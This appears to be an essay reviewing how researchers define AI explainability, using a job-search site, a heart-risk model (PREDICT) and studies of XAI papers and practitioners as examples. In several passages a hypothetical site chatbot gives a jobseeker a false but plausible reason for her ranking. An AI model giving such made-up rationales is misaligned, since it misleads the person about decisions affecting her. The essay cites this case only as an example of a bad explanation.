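- **Explainable system:** system *Sₑ*, in context *Cₑ*, has some means *M* of producing an explanation *E* of *X*, which belongs to system *Sₓ* in context *Cₓ*, for group *G* and goal *θ*.

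If *Sₑ* and *Sₓ* are the same system, that system is self-explainable. This definition is broader than the one in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, which covers only explanations of behaviour at runtime.

Having two contexts makes it possible to describe timing. In one of Leue and colleagues' examples, a smart coffee machine refuses a man's order. He gives up, and later an app on his phone tells him that the machine was cleaning itself. Leue and colleagues call this explanation post-hoc because it comes after the event. Elsewhere in XAI, "post-hoc" usually describes a method applied to a finished model, so an attribution that Ana sees alongside her results could be post-hoc in that sense but not in Leue and colleagues' sense.

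The wording also makes it unclear which system is explainable. Read literally, the second part describes the system that gives the explanation. But in the paper's later list of requirements, "explainable" describes the system that someone wants explained. If an auditor's software can explain the job-search site, it makes more sense to call the site explainable and the software an explainer.

### Filling in the variables

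The table fills in the synthesis for Ana and for the auditor. Ana asks about the new vacancy that did not appear on her first page, and the auditor is assumed to have found that women see worse-paid jobs than equally qualified men.

| Variable | Meaning | Ana | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sₓ* | The system explained | The job-search site | The job-search site |
| *X* | The explanandum | Why one vacancy missed the first page | Why women see worse-paid jobs |
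| *Cₓ* | The context of what happened | One search on Monday evening | A year of searches by all users |
| *Sₑ* | The system that explains | The site's chatbot | Separate audit software |
| *M* | The means of explaining | Comparing two vacancies' scores | Comparing results for similar men and women |
| *Cₑ* | The context of the explanation | On her phone, on Tuesday | In an office, during an investigation |
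| *G* | The target group | Jobseekers without technical training | Discrimination auditors |
| *R* | The representative | Ana | The auditor |
| *θ* | The goal | Decide whether to look at later pages | Decide whether the site broke the law |
| *I* | The information | The job is twice as far away as the last one on the first page | How much each input contributes to the pay gap |

The information in Ana's column helps her because she doesn't mind a long drive. If the site puts jobs on later pages only because they are far away, she should look at those pages too. The same information wouldn't help the auditor, because one woman's commute is very weak evidence about a year of searches.

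The same recipient may need different information when her goal changes. Suppose Ana instead wants to check whether the site has read her CV correctly. The distance no longer helps, and she needs a list of the five required skills that the site has recorded her as having.

Changing the recipient can have the same effect. An engineer who asks about the same vacancy could use the statement "closeness is 0.2 and its weight is 20". Most jobseekers would not know what that meant, so it would not help them understand and would not be an explanation for them.

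The synthesis covers most of Zhang and colleagues' dimensions. *Where* corresponds to the explanandum, its system and its context; *why* to the goal; *to whom* to the group and its representative; and *what* to the information. *How* is largely missing, because *M* is whatever enables a system to produce an explanation and doesn't specify whether the system reveals a reason or merely presents one. Leue and colleagues cover presentation in a separate list of nine requirements.

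### A test that covers every part of a model

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) uses fewer variables. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that achieves its purpose. An inaccurate account could therefore still be an explanation, but it wouldn't make the model explainable.

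Merry and colleagues use this to propose a test for *inherent explainability*, which means that people can explain the whole model and not just individual outputs. Researchers often assume that simple models, such as small decision trees, have this property. Merry and colleagues want to replace that assumption with something an auditor can check.

The test has three steps:

1. Divide the model into parts, and for each part write a claim about what it does, with evidence that the claim is true.
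2. Do the same for each combination of parts.
3. Continue until one final account covers the whole model, from its inputs to its outputs.

The scoring formula from the job-search example passes easily. One claim would be that each kilometre of distance lowers a vacancy's score by 0.4 points, up to 50 km. The evidence is that closeness falls from 1 to 0 over 50 km and has a weight of 20, and 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. Skill match, recency and popularity each need a similar claim. The account of how the parts combine is that the site adds the four results. This account is necessary because someone who knew only what each part did couldn't tell whether the site added or multiplied the results.

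Separating claims from evidence also helps when audiences differ in expertise. Merry and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand that a drug calms nerves by slowing the heart without being able to read the clinical trials. But by their standard, a feature attribution is not an explanation by itself, because it contains no claim about how the model behaves. It can only serve as evidence for such a claim.

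### The heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it. It has 12 predictors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and three terms for interactions between them.

Their explanation has 12 accounts of individual predictors, four of groups of predictors and one of the whole model. For age, the claim is that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8%. The evidence is the model's coefficient for age, which is 0.0756 for women. PREDICT uses coefficients as exponents, and e^0.0756 is about 1.08, an increase of 8%. The accounts also cover interactions between predictors. For example, diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 but raises it by less than half at 70.

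The whole-model account explains how these effects combine. PREDICT adds the coefficients and then converts the total into a risk, so in effect it multiplies the individual increases. For example, a woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol who has none of the other risk factors has a five-year risk of about 1.7%. Smoking alone would raise it to 3.1%, and diabetes alone to 2.9%. Adding the two increases would give a risk of about 4.3% for a woman with both, but the model gives 5.3%.

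Merry and colleagues used generative AI to draft the explanation and then checked it by hand, but they missed some errors. They claim that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence they give shows an increase of only 8–9%. In their account of the demographic group, they say that all the coefficients are statistically significant, but in their account of family history, they say that its coefficient is not significant for women. The test requires every account to be valid, so the published explanation doesn't quite pass. The errors would be easy to correct, so PREDICT itself would probably pass. A reader can find these errors just by comparing each claim with its evidence, which is an advantage of the method.

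### Sufficient but not necessary

Merry and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary for inherent explainability, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way. Their formal definition conflicts with this because it uses "iff" (if and only if), which would make the test necessary too. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since nobody has shown that dividing a model into parts is the only way to explain it.

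Passing the formal test is sufficient only if the audience can also understand the result and use it for its purpose. Merry and colleagues discuss a model that adds up 10,000 inputs. Someone could truthfully describe each input and state that the model adds them all. Merry and colleagues accept that this description would meet the formal conditions, but that most audiences would probably learn nothing useful from it. Grouping the inputs might help, as it does for PREDICT, but 10,000 arbitrary inputs may have no meaningful groups.

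The test also explains why dense neural networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, are hard to explain. Merry and colleagues describe a small one with 336 connections. Any subset of the connections could in theory be a meaningful part, which gives 2^336 possibilities, or about 10^101. They conclude that finding the meaningful parts is intractable. The number alone doesn't prove this, because a sparse network with 100 connections has about 10^30 subsets, also too many to check one by one, yet they expect sparse networks to be easier to explain. Their better argument is that the missing connections in a sparse network give clues about where one part ends and another begins, which a dense network lacks.

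Merry and colleagues point out that a model can pass the test for inherent explainability and still be wrong about the world. A complete account of the job-search formula would include the weight for distance, but it would not show that the weight is too high for people in the countryside. Explainability also depends on the audience. Merry and colleagues wrote the PREDICT explanation for academics experienced with predictive models, so it doesn't establish that the model is explainable to patients.

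### What counts as understanding?

All the formal definitions depend on understanding, or something close to it, but leave it undefined. Rosenfeld and Richardson rely on it even more, because they use "explainability" to mean the understanding a user has actually achieved. On that view, nobody can know how explainable a system is before people have used it.

Chazette and colleagues reply that understanding makes explainability measurable, because researchers can use established methods such as questionnaires and usability tests. But Eiband's study of empty explanations showed that people can feel they understand when they have learned nothing, so a questionnaire about how well they understood might give a very different result from a test of what they can predict.

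Leue and colleagues accept that understanding has no uniform definition. They borrow an approach from Timo Speith and colleagues that treats it as a set of abilities, ranging from recognising something to being able to design it. Abilities are easier to test than a mental state, but Leue and colleagues require only "one or several" of them. If one is enough, Ana might count as understanding the ranking because she recognises the word "distance", even if she doesn't know how distance affected her results.

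The goal can help solve this problem. If Ana wants to decide whether to look at later pages, she should be able to predict that jobs like the one she asked about will tend to appear there. If the auditor wants to decide whether the site broke the law, she should be able to tell which inputs account for the pay gap. A definition could therefore require the abilities that the goal calls for, instead of just any ability. Someone would still have to decide which abilities each goal needs, but researchers could then test for them directly.

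### Must explanations be provably correct?

At the end of their paper, Leue and colleagues revise their definition of an explanation. The information now has to be "provably correct" and contribute "measurably" to understanding. They call information provably correct if someone can deduce it from models of the system and its context that are themselves provably correct.

This would exclude the chatbot's false claim about experience, but also most post-hoc explanations of neural networks. Some methods replace a complicated network with a simpler formula that behaves similarly for inputs close to Ana's. Because the formula is an approximation, a reason taken from it may be roughly right or quite wrong, and usually nobody can prove which.

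Some statements about neural networks would still meet the stricter definition. If an engineer changes the distance to 20 km, reruns the model and finds that the vacancy moves to the first page, she has shown that this counterfactual is true of the model, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. Her test doesn't explain why the network responds to distance in this way. Narrow statements about particular outputs would therefore meet the stricter definition more easily than general accounts of how a network works.

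Leue and colleagues defend the requirement in three ways. They argue that only correct information provides a proper basis for goals such as trust. They also say that the systems they consider are built from models, so engineers can explain them completely correctly. Finally, they describe an ambulance driver who approaches a junction he can't see clearly and asks a traffic system how to cross it safely, a situation in which a wrong answer could kill someone.

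Their second argument works better for a coffee machine than for a neural network. Engineers specify when a coffee machine should clean itself, but training determines how a network weighs its inputs, so there may be no specification from which to deduce the reasons. Leue and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that models of the context always simplify the world. The ambulance example is one of two scenarios they invented, so it illustrates the need for correctness but is not evidence of what users want. They also concede that these additional requirements "are not necessary for explanations", but they still want them in the definition.

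A definition based on understanding arguably excludes outright falsehoods without a separate rule about correctness. If Ana falsely believes that the employer wanted more experience, she misunderstands the ranking, so the claim has not helped her understand it. A separate rule may still be needed, because this argument works less well for approximations, which can improve someone's understanding while being slightly wrong. The argument also gives nobody a reason to check an explanation before using it.

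Merry and colleagues' standard is more flexible. They accept a claim about a model if it can be checked by a method that the intended audience considers adequate. The method could be a mathematical proof or an experiment, such as removing part of the model and observing what changes. A post-hoc explanation could qualify if experiments supported it. The weakness of this standard is that it relies on the audience's judgment, and jobseekers might accept very poor checks. A safer standard would require evidence that independent experts could reproduce, along with a statement of how far the explanation might be wrong.

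### Definition or template?

Chazette and colleagues concluded from their review that explainability has "several complementary" definitions, which differ in the aspects, contexts, explainers and addressees they refer to. They turned these differences into variables that each project can adjust.

People can therefore adopt the same definition and still disagree. One team might enter "mechanisms" as the aspect of the model to be explained, while another enters "reasons", because they have different views of what explainability is about. Both would be using the template correctly, but they might reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

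According to Leue and colleagues, Markus Langer and others argued in 2021 that such templates, or definitions with parameters, could help researchers identify aspects of explainability that they can measure and evaluate. For example, an auditor can test whether jobseekers without technical training can use a job site's explanations to tell why a vacancy missed the first page, but she can't test the general claim that the site is explainable. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), another paper by Langer and colleagues, offers a model of different stakeholders' aims as common ground for the disciplines involved.

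Langer's argument is convincing, and a template does settle a few things. Anyone who adopts one accepts that explainability depends on the audience, and so would have to consider NIST's definition incomplete because it mentions no audience. But filling in a template's blanks can't resolve disagreements about its fixed wording. Researchers still have to decide whether an explanation must produce understanding or only contribute to it, whether the system has to explain itself, and how good the evidence for an explanation must be.

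Under one reasonable set of choices, a system is explainable to a group, for a particular question and goal, if someone can give a typical member accurate information about the system that answers the question and enables them to do what the goal requires. Independent experts must be able to check the information. The site with ten unpublished rules would qualify for Ana's question if an engineer could explain the relevant rule to her. Neither the chatbot's false claim nor a printout of a neural network's parameters would make the site explainable.

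This definition is still a template, so a company could fill it in to suit itself, for example by naming its own engineers as the audience. Someone else may need to fill in the most important parts, as the EU's Court of Justice partly did when it required an explanation that the customer herself could understand.

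## Why has no comprehensive definition been agreed?

Nobody has tested why researchers have failed to agree on a definition, but several causes are plausible. Researchers built explanation methods before deciding what the methods should achieve, different communities use the same words differently, and studies often define explainability one way but measure something else. Some researchers also disagree about whether anyone can explain a neural network at all, which a better-worded definition would not resolve.

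Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the missing definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) already called the task of interpretation underspecified and described researchers' reasons for wanting it as "diverse and occasionally discordant". Ten years later, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) still calls a formal definition of explanations the "holy grail".

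### Methods came first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has reversed the natural order of research by developing methods before setting objectives. To find out what researchers work on, they searched the abstracts of papers from three leading machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, for "explainable", "interpretable" and related words. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 617. They then used the model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

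| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Focus on mathematical theory | 20% |
| Propose a new way to measure explainability | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Include a study with real users | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the model's 12,000 or so answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). This is a very small sample, and errors distort estimates most when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, 12% of papers would appear to contain a formal definition even if none did. If all its errors were missed definitions, the true share would be about 23%. Either way, most of the papers don't contain one. Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the exercise on two 2025 conferences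 and found even fewer definitions, with none in the computer vision papers and one in about 4% of the language technology papers.

The question also covered only mathematical definitions, so a paper that defined explainability carefully in words would have counted as a "no". A settled field could produce similar numbers, since researchers who improve image classifiers rarely define accuracy because they all mean the same thing by it. The 11% is a problem only because explainability researchers have no shared definition.

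The same team's survey of people who use these methods shows the consequences more clearly. Its main results cover 34 researchers and practitioners, about 70% of them in universities. Of these, 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust, 53% to debug models and 9% to comply with regulations. Together they had used 40 methods, and the 24 who used feature attributions mentioned 16 different techniques. More people chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%).

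Some of this variety is reasonable, since people with different goals may need different methods. But even a single method can give different answers depending on its settings. LIME, a popular tool, explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar inputs, and the user has to decide how similar they should be. Suppose the job-search site uses a neural network, and Ana's vacancy is 40 km away. A formula fitted to distances between 35 and 45 km might show that distance hardly matters, while one fitted to every distance up to 50 km might show that it matters more than anything else. To choose between them, the user has to know what the explanation should capture, which LIME doesn't specify. About a quarter of the respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's settings.

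Still, about three-quarters of respondents said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. But if people find a method useful without a definition, they have little reason to wait for one.

Perhaps researchers don't need to wait for an agreed definition. Deep learning also advanced by trial and error, well ahead of any theory of why it worked, and definitions of explainability might similarly emerge from practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could at least measure their progress, because predictions became more accurate on shared tests. Explainability researchers have no comparable measure. This is a good reply, but it suggests that they might need an agreed test more urgently than an agreed definition. The same paper asks what the equivalent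 would be of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers.

### The same words with different meanings

Even people in one branch of AI use the main terms differently. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in language technology between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven considered explainability and interpretability interchangeable, and the others distinguished them. Ten said explainability is about why a model produced an output, and ten said interpretability is about the model's inner workings.

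These majority meanings are almost the reverse of NIST's, in which explainability is about mechanisms and interpretability is about what an output means. An engineer and an auditor could therefore sign a contract requiring the job-search site to be "explainable", with the engineer planning to supply a reason for each ranking and the auditor expecting an account of the scoring mechanism.

Dhaini and colleagues also report that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than academic researchers did. The evidence is weak, because they give no figures for this comparison and only five or six of the interviewees were academics (the paper gives both numbers). The difference is still plausible, since practitioners need their colleagues to understand them, while academics can base a paper on a new distinction.

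Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that computer scientists do not necessarily use "interpretability" as it is used in philosophy or ordinary language.

Even researchers who ask for clearer definitions have trouble with the terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "XAI" for post-hoc methods and exclude models that people can read directly. But their language model classified half of the papers they analysed as mainly about models designed to be interpretable, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations. They had included "interpretable" as a search word to avoid missing post-hoc work that used it, so their percentages describe a wider field than the one they define.

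The lack of a shared vocabulary causes confusion, but it can't be the main reason why researchers haven't agreed on a definition. If they disagreed only about words, a glossary would solve the problem, because an auditor who knew that an engineer swapped the meanings of two terms could translate between them.

### A dispute about what anyone can explain

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a split between researchers who believe that only models designed to be explainable can be explained and those who believe that black boxes can be explained too. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for the first view, on the grounds that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable, while interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes.

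A definition of explanation could easily favour one side of the debate over post-hoc accounts of neural networks. Requiring an explanation to match exactly what the model computed would exclude most of these accounts and largely settle the debate in Rudin's favour. A definition that allowed helpful approximations would include the accounts she warns against. Neither side can adopt the other's definition without conceding much of the argument.

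Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explaining*, accuse XAI researchers of redefining "explanation" to suit themselves. They call it a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that hides a wide range of things people don't yet know how to relate. They say XAI researchers now use it for rationales produced after an output, which may not be the actual reasons for it. This criticism applies to the ISO/IEC draft, which accepts justifications that played no part in a decision, but not to Leue and colleagues, who want explanations to be provably correct. Nirenburg and colleagues have an interest in the dispute, since they are developing a rival kind of system that reasons from explicit knowledge.

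Critics of XAI can choose convenient definitions too. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, say that XAI typically explains a black box with a second model that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. XAI can't succeed under this definition because, they reason, if the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a black box.

They go on to derive a paradox, which arises only if an explanation has to be either perfect or worthless. A perfect second model makes the whole arrangement unnecessary, while an imperfect one needs a third to explain how it relates to the first, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end. But an engineer can measure how good an approximation is without a third model. She can run the scoring network and its simpler substitute on 1,000 vacancies and count how often they agree about which ones belong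 on the first page. If they agree on 950, she can tell Ana that the simpler account is usually right, and how often it isn't.

### Measuring something else

Experiments could help settle some of these disputes, but only if researchers measured explainability as they had defined it. Zhang and colleagues found 126 measurements of explainability in the user studies they reviewed and sorted them into six groups.

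| Group | Measurements | Most common |
|---|---|---|
| Users' experience | 29 | Usefulness (14), satisfaction (10) |
| Usability | 26 | Whether the explanation is understandable (10) |
| Intrinsic qualities | 23 | Accuracy and fidelity (14) |
| Format and presentation | 21 | What information is present (9) |
| Ethics | 14 | Transparency (7) |
| Interaction with the explanation | 13 | Clicks (5) |

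Usefulness and accuracy were the most common individual measures, followed by satisfaction and understandability. The reviewers class only one group of measures, which includes clicks and time spent, as objective. The other 113 measurements mainly recorded participants' own judgements. This is a particular problem for accuracy, because people who can't see how a model works can't easily judge whether an explanation is faithful to it.

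Understanding is the most common aim in definitions, but only 10 of the 126 measurements were about whether something was understandable. One questionnaire used the statement "This explanation-component is understandable", which is about the explanation, not the system. Ana could agree with it and still be wrong about why her vacancy ranked low. However, the reviewers focused more on measures of explanations themselves than on their effects, so the count may leave out some tests of understanding. Three further studies measured "explainability" without defining it.

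Researchers can define explainability in terms of understanding but measure satisfaction instead, as in this invented experiment. A team defines explainability as a job-search site's ability to make jobseekers understand their job rankings. It shows 50 people a friendly caption, "We picked these jobs with you in mind!", and another 50 a plain one, "This job lost points because it is far from your home." Everyone then rates the statement "I was satisfied with the explanations" from 1 to 5. The friendly caption averages 4.4 and the plain one 3.6, so the team reports that the site is more explainable with the friendly caption.

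Suppose the team had also asked which of two new vacancies the site would rank higher. People who saw the friendly caption might be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and people who saw the plain one 75%. By the team's own definition, the plain caption would be better. A team that measured only satisfaction would never discover this, and it would have no reason to change its definition because no result could conflict with it. Incompatible definitions can therefore remain in use together for years.

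Zhang and colleagues call the disconnect between definition, design and evaluation a key finding of their review. They give overall totals and don't compare each study's definition with its measures, so the number of mismatched studies is unknown. They suggest that a team studying trust should use a questionnaire and also record whether people accept or reject the system's advice. They also suggest that a team studying understanding could ask people to think aloud, which would show what they believe the system is doing.

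Many researchers don't involve users at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainability and related topics. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these papers and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

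That figure is almost certainly too low. To count, a paper had to use a word like "user" or "human" just before a word like "test", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", which is a very common term. Suh and colleagues reply that even a figure ten times higher would be only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the papers they reviewed, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found them in about 20% of papers from 2014 to 2020. These reviews cover different kinds of papers, but in all of them most papers had no user study.

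Some of the tests that did involve people were poor. According to Suh and colleagues, many papers asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Participants then have to use their own definitions of explainability, so the experiment can't test the researchers' definition. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

Researchers who test explanations without users often check faithfulness, but they also disagree about how to do it. Some scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes. Others remove the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, and some also retrain the model without those inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same method. In the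 survey, 44% of practitioners said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct.

### Should researchers drop the term?

Some critics think researchers should stop looking for a definition. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Treating it as the goal makes them overlook other ways to achieve those aims. Krishnan therefore recommends discussing the aims directly where possible.

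The auditor's work supports this argument. She can test whether the job-search site shows women worse-paid jobs by comparing its results for equally qualified men and women, without any explanation from the site. Grote (2023) takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works well beyond the cases it learned from or to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

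But people sometimes need to understand the system. The auditor's comparison could reveal a pay gap without showing what caused it, and the engineer would need to know the cause to repair the model properly. European law also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, so judges would have to decide what counts as an explanation even if researchers stopped using the word.

Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems' outputs, and they want this verification to replace most attempts to explain black boxes to users. They compare this with paracetamol, which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice accompanied by explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations evidently didn't protect the clinicians,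 but Afroogh and colleagues don't say how much biased advice lowered accuracy without explanations, so the figure doesn't show that explanations made things worse.

Verification is a good way to find out whether a system works, which for many purposes matters more than knowing how it works. It is less helpful to someone the system has failed. If the site's rankings were certified to suit 90% of jobseekers, Ana still would not know why hers are so bad, or whether she could do anything about it.

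The proposal is also narrower than its title suggests, because it targets post-hoc explanations meant to build users' trust. Technical analysis of models would continue under the name "Model-Centered Interpretability", alongside "User-Sensible AI" (systems adapted to particular groups of users) and "AI Epistemology" (research on how AI produces knowledge). Afroogh and colleagues need a glossary of 17 entries to make their case, including one that distinguishes an "explanation attempt" from an "interpretation attempt", so researchers who gave up the old terms would soon be arguing about the new ones.

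### Several concepts instead of one

A less drastic option is to keep the term but accept that it covers several concepts. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) proposes distinguishing types of interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it. On the job-search site, an engineer could use the click records to explain why distance has a large weight, or use that weight to explain why one vacancy scored 57. Both are explanations, and researchers don't need to decide which is the real one.

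The best argument for this view is that many apparent disagreements disappear once people say which type they mean. For example, NIST and the language-technology experts can both be right if NIST is describing mechanisms and the experts are describing reasons for outputs.

However, accepting several concepts gives nobody a reason to reject a bad one. The chatbot that told Ana the employer wanted more experience produced a plausible rationale, and someone could easily propose a type of explanation that includes such rationales. To exclude that type, supporters of several concepts would have to agree on a minimum that every type must meet, such as accuracy. Setting that minimum would reopen part of the dispute between the two camps. Most of the public would also be unaware of the distinctions, because they would see only the word "explainable" on a company's website.

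### One standard or many narrow definitions?

Most of the experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues wanted common definitions. Some of those in industry also said that unclear requirements in new regulations, such as the EU's AI Act, made compliance difficult. The case for a shared definition is strong, because without one a company can choose a definition that its system already meets, and two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

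But a single definition would not prevent this if it left the audience unspecified, as ISO/IEC's and the software engineers' templates do. A more detailed universal definition would be too specific, because requirements written for a medical tool might make little sense for a film recommender. It could also require researchers to use a poor measure, such as satisfaction, before they had found a better one.

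Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a method define the specific problem it addresses, including what they are explaining and to whom. This fits Rudin's view that interpretability means different things in different domains. Their main example of a precise objective is the counterfactual explanation, for which researchers look for the smallest change that would alter an output. For a system that gives scores, the objective can take this form:

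minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*

Here *x* is the present set of inputs, *x′* is a changed set, *f* is the model's score, *t* is the score required and *d* measures the size of the change. The vacancy scored 57 and needed 65. If *d* is the sum of the changes in the four inputs, two more skills (a change of 0.2) is a better answer than a job half as far away (a change of 0.4), because the change is smaller. A reader can check the answer by looking for an even smaller change that also reaches 65.

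Many claims about explanations are much harder to check. Researchers often say they have found "human-understandable concepts" inside a model without defining what a concept is, so it is unclear what result would prove them wrong. Concept-based explanations were nevertheless the most common topic in the 617 papers, at 31%.

A precise definition can still give a useless answer. If *d* counts how many inputs change, gaining two skills and halving the distance are equally good, since each changes one input. If *d* measured the weeks of effort each change would take Ana, the answer might be different again. The formula doesn't determine which measure is right. As Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge, a counterfactual may also involve changing something a person can't change, such as her age.

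Narrow definitions and a common standard can work together, however. The standard could require every explanation to be accurate and every company to name its audience, and let each industry specify the questions that explanations must answer and the tests they must pass. For job-search sites, one test might be whether most jobseekers without technical training can use the explanation to predict which of two vacancies will rank higher. A site could pass or fail this test with any kind of model, so researchers could still disagree about whether anyone can really explain a neural network.
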